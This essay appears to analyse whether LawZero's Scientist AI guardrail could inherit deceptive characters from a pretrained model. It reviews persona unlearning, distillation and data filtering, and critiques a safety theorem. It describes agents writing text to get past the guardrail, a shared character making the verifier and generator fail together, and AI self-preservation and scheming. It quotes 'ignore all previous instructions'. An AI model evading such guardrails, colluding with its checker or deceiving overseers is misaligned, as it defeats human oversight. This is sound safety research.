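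If distance from the pretrained model's outputs determines what survives, the runs that share an optimum should preserve the keeper about equally well once they are equally close to that optimum, and the run on other authors' explanations should preserve him less well. If random drift determines it instead, he should fade in all the long runs, and tripling the learning rate should make him fade about nine times as fast. Repeating the GFlowNet run separately with a KL penalty on the training prompts, a KL penalty on general text, and a pull toward the pretrained weights would show which of these protects him.

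Researchers should also run every experiment with two versions of the fine-tuning data. One would include weather reports written by the keeper, so that the model had to account for his lies to explain the reports, and the other would never mention him. If he survived the longest runs only with the first version, then training the model to estimate what is true would itself be preserving him.

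## Ways to remove the characters or avoid acquiring them

If posterior training leaves a character in the weights, developers could try to remove it afterwards, or they could keep the model from learning it to begin with. Editing a finished model can take minutes, whereas filtering or relabelling the pretraining text means training a new network from scratch. Copying a model into a fresh network can take nearly as much compute as training from scratch.

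### Erasing a persona from a trained model

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, try to make a chosen persona hard to bring out even when the model is prompted for it. The five personas are sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each is paired with a desirable counterpart, which for the impolite assistant is a respectful one who can still be blunt. The original model answers each question twice, once when told to be condescending and once when told to be courteous. A second language model discards pairs in which either answer doesn't follow its instruction, and 400 pairs are used for training.

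Their method, PACE (Persona Contrastive Erasure), first computes a persona vector from the two sets of answers and scales it to length one. Call it *v*. PACE then looks at the activation in one layer just before the model starts to answer. Let hₜ be that activation after the condescending instruction, and h_c the original model's activation after the courteous one. The main loss is the average over all pairs of

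max(0, v·hₜ − v·h_c + m)

where *m* is a margin of zero or more. Training lowers the projection of hₜ on the persona vector until it is at least *m* below that of h_c, and then the loss stops pushing. Another loss turns the remaining part of hₜ towards the remaining part of h_c, which gives the model a sensible answer to move to. In a test on sycophancy in Gemma-4-12B, either loss alone produced a forgetting score below 20, and the two together reached 59.2.

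A language model assigns the forgetting score by judging how strongly each answer expresses the persona. A score of 100 means it found no trace. The table shows scores before and after PACE, on instructions and questions held out from training.

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 0.5 → 79.6 | 0.2 → 77.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 75.5 |
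| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 |
| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 83.4 → 97.6 | 26.9 → 97.8 |

Each edit took 75 updates. For Llama that is about a minute and a half of training on one processor, not counting the preparation.

Training a model away from particular answers is less reliable. Li and colleagues used one such method, NPO, to train Llama away from its impolite answers for 30 updates. The share of tokens in the original rude answers that the model predicted correctly fell from 97.9% to 80.0%, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, because the model was still rude in different words. Two other methods scored above 70, but only by damaging the model so badly that most of its answers were too garbled for the judge to rate. With more training and tuned settings, NPO's forgetting score reached 49.0 for impoliteness and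 99.5 for sycophancy but stayed at 8.8 for hallucination, so suppressing answers sometimes suppresses the persona too.

PACE holds up fairly well against other prompts. When an attacking model had five attempts at rewording each request, Llama's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 90 for the other three personas. These tests all measure suppression, and Li and colleagues leave testing after further fine-tuning to future work, so their results don't show how quickly a persona would come back.

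The form of PACE's loss suggests that a character removed this way could come back quickly. For both sycophancy and evil in Llama, the loss is computed from the activation at layer 16 of 32. Later layers don't affect that activation, so they get no gradient from the loss, and training leaves them unchanged apart from any weight decay. The layers that turn the evil direction into evil text are probably among them. If so, PACE has stopped certain prompts from producing the direction but hasn't changed how the later layers respond to it. Adding the vector back at layer 16 of the edited model would be an easy way to check.

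The edits lowered the models' average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions in 13 of the 15 cases, by up to 5.7 points. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model predicts people, the ability whose loss would matter most for a guardrail. Erasure also conflicts with the objective of a posterior sampler. In the example of the one-sided text, a perfect sampler writes 53% of its explanations as an advocate, so a sampler that can no longer write as an advocate gets that posterior wrong.

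### Copying the sampler into a fresh network

An edited network still has most of its old weights. Developers can get rid of them by distillation, training a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher).

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the starting weights matter. One network with 100 million parameters had learned English and Korean, and another had learned only English. They trained the bilingual network and a randomly initialized one to match the English-only network's outputs on both English and Korean text, and both ended up matching it almost perfectly. When they then trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual network recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialized one learned it about as slowly as the English-only network did. They found the same pattern when the skill was multiplication and division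 instead of Korean.

The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have been in their weights. Similarly, a pretrained model that matched the posterior exactly could still have weights that let it relearn a character quickly.

A fresh student avoids this because of what its loss can see:

L = E_{x∼D} KL( teacher(· | x) ‖ student(· | x) )

D is the collection of texts used for distillation. The teacher affects the loss only through its output probabilities on those texts, so the student can't copy a capacity that never affects them. Two teachers with the same outputs on D will train the same student, apart from randomness, even if the car dealer survives in only one teacher's weights.

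The protection therefore depends on D. A strong penalty might reduce the dealer's probability to about five in a million. A student that gives him one in a billion instead adds only about 0.00004 to the divergence, so training would barely push it to learn him. But if D contains the opening pages of a novel about a car dealer, the teacher may give his lines a high probability there. A student that can't predict them will then have a large divergence, and training will teach it to write as him.

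Lee and colleagues deal with this by applying an ordinary unlearning method before they distil, so that the teacher's outputs on Korean text are already uninformative. A posterior sampler that hasn't been through unlearning may continue fiction much as the pretrained model did. The quality of the unlearning also matters. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher got 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget right and 62% of those it was meant to retain, while a better teacher got 1.3% and 80%. The worse teacher's student resisted relearning less well.

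Distillation needs far more computation than an edit. The version that only partly overwrites the old weights with noise, at its strongest setting, matched the resistance of a network retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. When Lee and colleagues tried a mild setting on Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not pretrained themselves, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. They suspect they trained it too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining corpus contained.

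For a scientist model, limiting D to a narrow set of explanations would leave out many characters but also much of what the teacher knows about people, while broad text would pass on both. Developers could reduce this tradeoff by having the student copy the teacher's judgments instead of its prose. The teacher would estimate the probability that the dealer would deny the fault, and the student would learn that probability without having to write the denial. The student would still have to represent the dealer well enough to predict him, but it would not have been trained to speak in his voice.

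### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the pretraining data works very well for keeping some kinds of knowledge out of a network. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter discarded any document with two or more terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

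The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Models protected only after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid one of those later protections, which scrambles the activations produced by dangerous text, but it left the filtered models as ignorant of the missing material as before. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

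O'Brien and colleagues' results are much less encouraging for character traits. They also tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks any better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can find nearly all of it. Tendencies such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model could presumably still learn them from the remaining text.

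Agency is even harder to filter out. A word like "pathogen" is a useful warning sign because most documents don't contain it, but no particular words mark a writer who wants something. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, people write in order to persuade, entertain or coordinate. This is obvious in advertisements and excuses, but someone writing a methods section also wants the reviewers to accept it. A filter strict enough to exclude purposeful writing might leave little besides instrument readings and program output.

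A model would also relearn how to be a liar more easily than it would relearn dangerous biology. The developers of the dangerous-biology dataset say that it, two related datasets and their test questions cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect the difficulty of getting good training data to be a serious obstacle to undoing their filtering. Any library has plenty of examples of liars, so that obstacle wouldn't prevent a model from learning to be one.

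A more realistic target would be one kind of character, such as the fictional AI that deceives its makers. A filter could find many of the stories about it because they have a recognizable subject. Removing them might well make plans like the paperclip scheme that Claude Opus 4 produced less likely. But the filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Likewise, a model that understands human liars and is given a description of a rogue AI could probably combine the two.

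A Predictor trained without any text about scheming AIs would be poor at recognizing one, and that is where a guardrail most needs to be accurate. O'Brien and colleagues describe two projects in which models trained on data filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. The projects' researchers speculated that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

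### Training from scratch on contextualized text

LawZero's proposal keeps the liars' statements in the training data but records them as things that somebody said. LawZero claims that a Predictor trained this way has no incentive to imitate the liars. It also expects the system to resist jailbreaks. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system should process this as a record that someone wrote those words, and should not obey because it was never trained to follow instructions in text. LawZero also cites Anthropic's finding that training on text that mentions bad behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way, and argues that contextualizing text in this way removes the cause.

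Whether this prevents the network from acquiring characters depends on what counts as acquiring them. The Predictor still has to model the dealer to predict what he says, so it would not lack him the way an English-only network lacks Korean.

The format can plausibly prevent the habit of answering as the dealer. An ordinary language model spends its whole pretraining producing the next words of whoever is speaking. The Predictor learns to give a number, and training doesn't reward it for taking the dealer's side in the syntax reserved for facts. This is an advantage over fine-tuning a pretrained model, which already has the habit.

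Still, the label on the text works rather like the password in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, which were fairly easy to unlock even when the lock had been there from the start of training. Contextualized training would constantly use the ability behind the label, because most of its records are of people saying things. The comparison isn't exact, since the locked models already wrote out their answers and the Predictor gives only probabilities. To get the dealer's speech, someone would have to query the Predictor word by word or add and train an output layer.

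The network could also learn to treat the syntax for facts as another character's voice. It could fit every record written in that syntax by learning what a careful record keeper would write. Asked whether the gearbox is sound, it would then predict the record keeper's entry, which might simply repeat the inspection certificate the dealer supplied. This network has the same loss on observed facts as one that estimates the truth. The two differ on claims that no record settles, where the objective should favour whichever treatment better explains everything people said.

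Bengio and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that the meaning of a factual statement about something unobserved has to come from the whole pattern of evidence, not from its wording alone. Training has to achieve this, and the format doesn't guarantee that it will. A record keeper would at least be a less dangerous character than the dealer, since he has nothing to sell. The more likely harm is that the Predictor would inherit the errors of official sources.

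LawZero's case for prevention so far rests on the design. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating the components step by step. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that some of the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

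A variant of the experiment with the invented lighthouse keeper could measure how well the contextualized format prevents a network from learning a character. Researchers would pretrain one network on contextualized text that includes him, one on the same text in its ordinary form, and a control on text without him, then compare how fast each learns to write as him. Teaching all three an unrelated character as well would show how much of any delay comes simply from having to write prose. If the contextualized network still learned to write as him much faster than the control, the format would have separated the character from the answers without preventing the network from learning him during pretraining.

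Contextualization will sometimes credit a claim to the wrong person or treat an ironic quotation as sincere. Even a reliable textbook enters the data as a set of claims, so the network has to infer that the book is reliable. Training also can't start from a pretrained model's knowledge of the world.

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a public version could be safe with two restrictions: users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how agents would behave. The second restriction would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position. But in the same overview, they want the system to answer whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people and companies respond to it. The guardrail couldn't operate under the second restriction either. In LawZero's example, the system won't tell a user whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin,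 because it estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. That estimate is largely a prediction of what the user would do next.

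## Whether suppressed characters weaken the safety argument

A guardrail has to predict what deceptive people will do. If developers make one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, it may also keep the ability to write as those people. For this to make Scientist AI dangerous, five premises all have to be true:

1. The system starts from a pretrained language model.
2. That model can write as characters who pursue goals, some of them by deception.
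3. Posterior fine-tuning leaves this capacity in the weights.
4. Some input, or some later training, gives such a character control of the system's answers.
5. Those answers can then cause serious harm.

### A pretrained starting point

LawZero says the finished Predictor would not start from a pretrained model. The reason Bengio and colleagues give, in a remark about contextualization, concerns meaning rather than characters. A statement in the syntax for facts has to get its meaning from a large amount of contextualized data, and the Predictor should be uncertain or abstain where the data leave that meaning unclear. A pretrained model would presumably already have confident interpretations learned from ordinary text.

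But LawZero's proposed short-term guardrail would start from a pretrained model, as would the fine-tuning experiments that Bengio and colleagues would accept as evidence, and the Explainer might too. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that part of the C$300 million will go towards computing infrastructure. That makes training from scratch more realistic for LawZero, but fine-tuning would probably still be cheaper for a company that already owns a frontier model.

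A defender could also accept that pretrained models write convincing schemers but deny that this matters, since people who write crime novels aren't usually criminals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio points out that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce self-preservation by itself, and he says only that imitation may reinforce it. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of such behavior, a sampler made from a base model would be much safer than one made from a trained agent.

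However, the 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing frontier model, and companies usually train such models with a lot of reinforcement learning. The argument also doesn't require the network to have goals of its own, because the guardrail will let the same actions through if the network only estimates harm as a schemer would.

The evidence that the capacity survives fine-tuning comes from other kinds of training, which suppressed abilities well before erasing them. The best reason to doubt that it would survive the training LawZero has in mind is the length of that training, since a long enough run erased most of a small network's ability in French. But a long run might erase only the ability to write as a liar, which a character might not need in order to distort a probability.

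### LawZero's safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely H would be if the answer were released and if the system gave no answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold α.

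A Predictor Q counts as dangerous if, over a whole deployment behind this guardrail, it still raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe:

logit Pₙ(H | deploy Q with its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer) > A_safe

The probabilities here come from the ideal posterior Pₙ, so the theorem doesn't cover a hazard that the dataset contains no evidence of. It also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

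Since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a dangerous Predictor has to make many coordinated underestimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 harmful turns with each, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

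For the theorem, they sort Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let ν₀ be the distribution of Predictors before training and νₜ the distribution after *t* steps. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Adding up the bands B gives

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ_B νₜ(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

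The proof is short because the theorem assumes that the cap exists. The result is reassuring only if R_shell and C_bad are both small, and nobody can compute either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because danger takes so much coordination. They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

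Random initialization gives the safety argument only limited support. A typical random network has no coherent goals, but it also predicts badly, so it belongs in a high-loss band. R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, where the relevant networks are the extremely rare random ones that happen to predict well. Those networks are capable, so we can't infer anything about them from the incompetence of a typical one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need a stronger claim that also covers these rare networks, and they support it with a geometric argument instead.

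### What a pretrained start does to the bound

The algebra works for any starting distribution that meets the theorem's conditions, random or not. Suppose one in a billion Predictors drawn from a random start would deceive in a coordinated way, compared with one in a thousand from a pretrained start. If these are the values of R_shell, the theorem gives the following limits on the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor.

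| Dangerous fraction at the start | Limit if C_bad is 10 | Limit if C_bad is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 100 million | One in a million |
| One in a thousand | One in 100 | No limit |

These are upper limits, so the second row means only that the theorem could no longer rule out 1% of fine-tuned Predictors being dangerous. With the larger value of C_bad, it wouldn't rule out any percentage.

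An appendix to the paper gives the starting distribution its own term in a more detailed bound:

νₜ(dangerous | B) ≤ exp[ K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B ]

The last term measures how rare dangerous patterns are among Predictors in the band under a neutral reference distribution. N_H is the number of patterns that would produce the harm, and K_B(t) measures how far training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident. K_B^μ is the term for the starting distribution, which Bengio and colleagues call "initialization distortion". It is zero for an ideally neutral start, and making dangerous patterns a million times more common raises it by log(10⁶), or about 13.8.

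Bengio and colleagues point out that this term can be favourable if the network begins with every probability near one half. Its logits are then near zero, while a false estimate of 1% needs a logit of about −4.6. A pretrained model doesn't begin this way. Developers could give it a new output layer that does, but the layers underneath would still be pretrained.

LawZero could fairly reply that a factor of a million hardly matters if a pretrained start only multiplies the dangerous fraction and the numbers are anything like those in the chatbot example, where 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would become 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁴. But that tiny figure assumes that the 10,000 errors are independent, and a character could cause them all. Suppose that one starting model in a thousand puts a schemer in control, and that the schemer makes each of the required errors with probability 0.9999. It would make all 10,000 with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰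 ≈ 0.37, so about one starting model in 2,700 would be dangerous.

The same problem affects an example from the board game Go. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) supposes that one move in 100 is good and that a player needs about 100 good moves to win, so a random policy wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. This is correct for a random policy, but a network that had learned from expert games might choose a good move 90% of the time, and would then make 100 in a row about once in 38,000 games. Pretraining on human writing could similarly give a network much of the coordination that deception requires.

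The geometric argument has the same weak point. Its simplest version assumes that a Predictor's error points in a random direction in a *d*-dimensional space, and that *m* of the dimensions matter for the harm. The Predictor is dangerous if a large enough share of the error's squared length falls in those *m* dimensions. With *d* = 1,000, *m* = 10 and a required share of one half, the paper's formula implies that the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most about 10⁻³⁵⁰. But if a pretrained network's errors varied along only 20 directions, and 10 of these mattered for the harm, the average share would already equal the required one half.

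Bengio and colleagues warn that the bound can collapse if the errors needed for harm line up with directions in which Predictors of similar loss vary a lot. Persona vectors are a plausible example, because moving a model's activations along one can change its answers to many different questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether a fine-tuned sampler's errors line up with persona vectors.

The cap on C_bad may also be harder to defend for a pretrained network. In emergent misalignment, models became broadly malicious although their training never rewarded broad malice. An honest objective shouldn't reward bad answers, but if contextualization kept mislabelling one source, it might accidentally teach the model to give some.

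Ordinary fine-tuning also breaks the theorem's condition that training never reach a set of Predictors that had probability zero at the start. Developers usually start from one particular pretrained model rather than drawing one at random, so the first update that changes the model's answers would violate this condition. With a fixed start, every band is also either empty or has a dangerous fraction of 0 or 1. Adding random noise to the pretrained weights could restore the condition, but R_shell would then depend on how common dangerous Predictors are around that model.

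The paper has a simpler result. If training brings the Predictor to the posterior Pₙ, the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses Pₙ itself, whatever network the developers began with. This is probably the best argument for a fine-tuned Scientist AI, because a character that never changes any answer can't make those answers dangerous.

But the result assumes that the Predictor becomes accurate on the questions it is likely to receive, and real training stops early. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions after finite training. They must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, because many small risks could add up. If each of 10,000 released answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001, and the increases added, the probability of harm would rise from one in a million to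 about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for evidence against their own claim by training many Predictors from independent starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a small R_shell, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Even if testers could recognize every dangerous Predictor, they would need to examine about 3,000 without finding one to be 95% confident that the dangerous fraction was below one in a thousand, and about three billion to be as confident that it was below one in a billion.

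### How a character might gain control

A dormant character might never become active. If one query in a billion evoked it, and the system handled a million queries a day, it would become active about once every three years. One bad estimate would rarely be enough to cause the harms that Bengio and colleagues consider, since these require many. Their Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so a character that appeared once would have no stored plan to continue. The system should also treat an order in a document as a record that somebody wrote it.

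These defences are weaker when the queries are related. A guardrail that watches one agent may receive thousands of queries about the same task, and Bengio and colleagues allow the context to include earlier queries. If something in that shared text evokes a character, it may do so in every query. The character wouldn't need a memory to answer consistently, because a fixed tendency to call this agent's actions harmless would be enough.

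The agent might also write the text that evokes the character, either by accident or because it is looking for a way past the guardrail. Bengio said in the same talk that designers will have to make sure agents don't exploit adversarial attacks on the guardrail. In a later paper, Bengio and colleagues hope for partial robustness to such attacks but leave them out of their safety argument.

Contextualization mainly prevents the system from obeying text as an instruction, but a character can appear without an instruction. A label attributing a line to a dealer is still evidence about who is speaking. Fine-tuning should teach the network to use this evidence only to predict the dealer, but on unusual text, recognizing him might still make the network answer as he would, as it did before fine-tuning.

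Bengio and colleagues require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. This should remove any tendency to underestimate harm, but only in contexts that come up often enough. Suppose the posterior gives a 30% chance of harm where the character would say 0.1%. The error has a KL divergence of about 1.46 nats. If only one training query in a million evokes the character, the error adds about 0.0000015 to the average loss, so a Predictor with this fault could fall in the same loss band as one without it.

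Later training could make a suppressed character active more often. The theorem covers every step of one training run, but the next run can use data from after deployment. If developers start that run from the old weights to save money, its starting distribution is whatever the previous run produced, including any characters that were suppressed but not removed. The developers would then need a new estimate of R_shell. Starting each run from fresh random weights would avoid this.

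### What a system can do with one number

Fornasiere and colleagues say that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Removing any one of these should greatly reduce the risk. A bathroom scale, for example, can only display weights. An estimator that returns a probability to three decimal places gives about ten bits of information per answer and can't send an email or run code. Even if the car dealer controlled the estimator completely, he could only change the number, not flatter the customer or invent a story about the gearbox.

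This is an advantage over a chat assistant, but how much harm an estimate can cause depends on what people use it for. If a guardrail uses the estimate to decide whether an agent may run code on a bank's servers, a false estimate of 0.1% can let the agent do something disastrous, even though the estimator itself has very few affordances.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, so the bank fails 5% of the time, but publishing a 90% chance starts a run, so it fails 90% of the time. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues want the surrounding program to choose between such forecasts by explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful one. But the program has to query the Predictor to learn what each forecast would cause. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate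 answers to these queries is an open problem, even without a character to distort them.

If nobody has to act on an estimate, a false one does less harm, but an accurate one is also less useful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested agents that were given forecasts from a world model, a model that predicts what an action will lead to. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B behaved less safely when it only received the forecasts, with either of two world models. When the forecasts constrained its actions, it behaved more safely but completed fewer tasks. The experiment didn't involve deceptive forecasts, but it suggests that a guardrail may need control over an agent's actions to be useful. A character that controlled the estimates would gain the same control.

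### The Explainer and a shared inheritance

Bengio and colleagues say that the system can show the user the Explainer's statements, not just a number, to explain its answer. If the Explainer can still write as the car dealer, he could use these statements to mislead the user. The guardrail, as they define it, weighs the effects of releasing the number, but a real system should also weigh the effects of releasing the explanation.

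Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator a lower safety standard because the estimator checks its work. They compare this arrangement to a court that checks a government, and to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but reliable verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

Probability theory supports this defence. If the Explainer proposes a statement *z*, a perfectly consistent Predictor satisfies

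Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z)

whatever *z* is. An Explainer that proposed only convenient statements would therefore have no effect on the average answer. A perfectly consistent Predictor would also gain no accuracy from an Explainer, though. The design includes one partly because a network's quick answers can be inconsistent, and then the choice of statement matters.

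Suppose someone asks whether a car's gearbox will fail within a year. The Explainer could propose the statement that the inspection certificate is genuine. If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9, and puts the risk of failure at 0.05 if the statement is true and 0.5 if it is false, the answer is 0.095. The Explainer could instead propose that the dealer knows of a fault. If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, with risks of 0.7 and 0.1, the answer is 0.34. A buyer who rejects any car with a risk above 0.2 would accept this one in the first case and reject it in the second. Training should reduce such inconsistencies, but an Explainer biased towards the dealer could exploit any that remained.

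The check also becomes much weaker if developers make both parts from the same pretrained model. Suppose the Explainer gives misleading explanations for 1% of questions and the Predictor fails to detect 1% of those explanations. If these failures are independent, a misleading explanation gets through once in 10,000 questions. But if the same character tends to become active in both parts on the same questions, the Predictor might miss half of the misleading explanations, and one would get through in every 200 questions.

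Fornasiere and colleagues also rely on the generator to check the estimator. They expect exchanges between the two to make any hidden preferences in the estimator easier to discover, because the system has to put its causal reasoning into words. But a generator with the same character might give a plausible reason for each false estimate. They also suggest that another instance of the system could filter out dangerous questions from users. But a second copy of the same network would have the same weaknesses, so it would add little protection against a character that the first had inherited.

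Bengio and colleagues reply to a related worry, that the Predictor might have information it doesn't report. They argue that a convincing explanation that doesn't support its conclusion will make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. This should catch clumsy lies, but novels contain many characters who lie consistently. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden process in the weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the theorem to show that such a process is unlikely, so starting from a pretrained model weakens this defence as well.

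If the Explainer came from a pretrained model but the Predictor started from random weights, their failures should coincide less often. The Explainer could still influence the Predictor, because its statements help determine which unobserved claims the Predictor learns to judge. The Explainer has to include whether each claim asserted in the data is true, but it could tend to leave out other explanations, such as a speaker's hidden motive.

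*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. To guard against an inherited character, the verifier should have separate weights and should not share a pretrained model with the part it checks. Developers could test for a shared weakness by asking one Predictor the same questions about harm with statements from different Explainers, including some trained from scratch. If the Predictor's estimates of harm fell whenever it and the Explainer came from the same pretrained model, that would be a clear warning. Agreement among Explainers made from different pretrained models would be less reassuring, since companies train these models on much of the same human writing.
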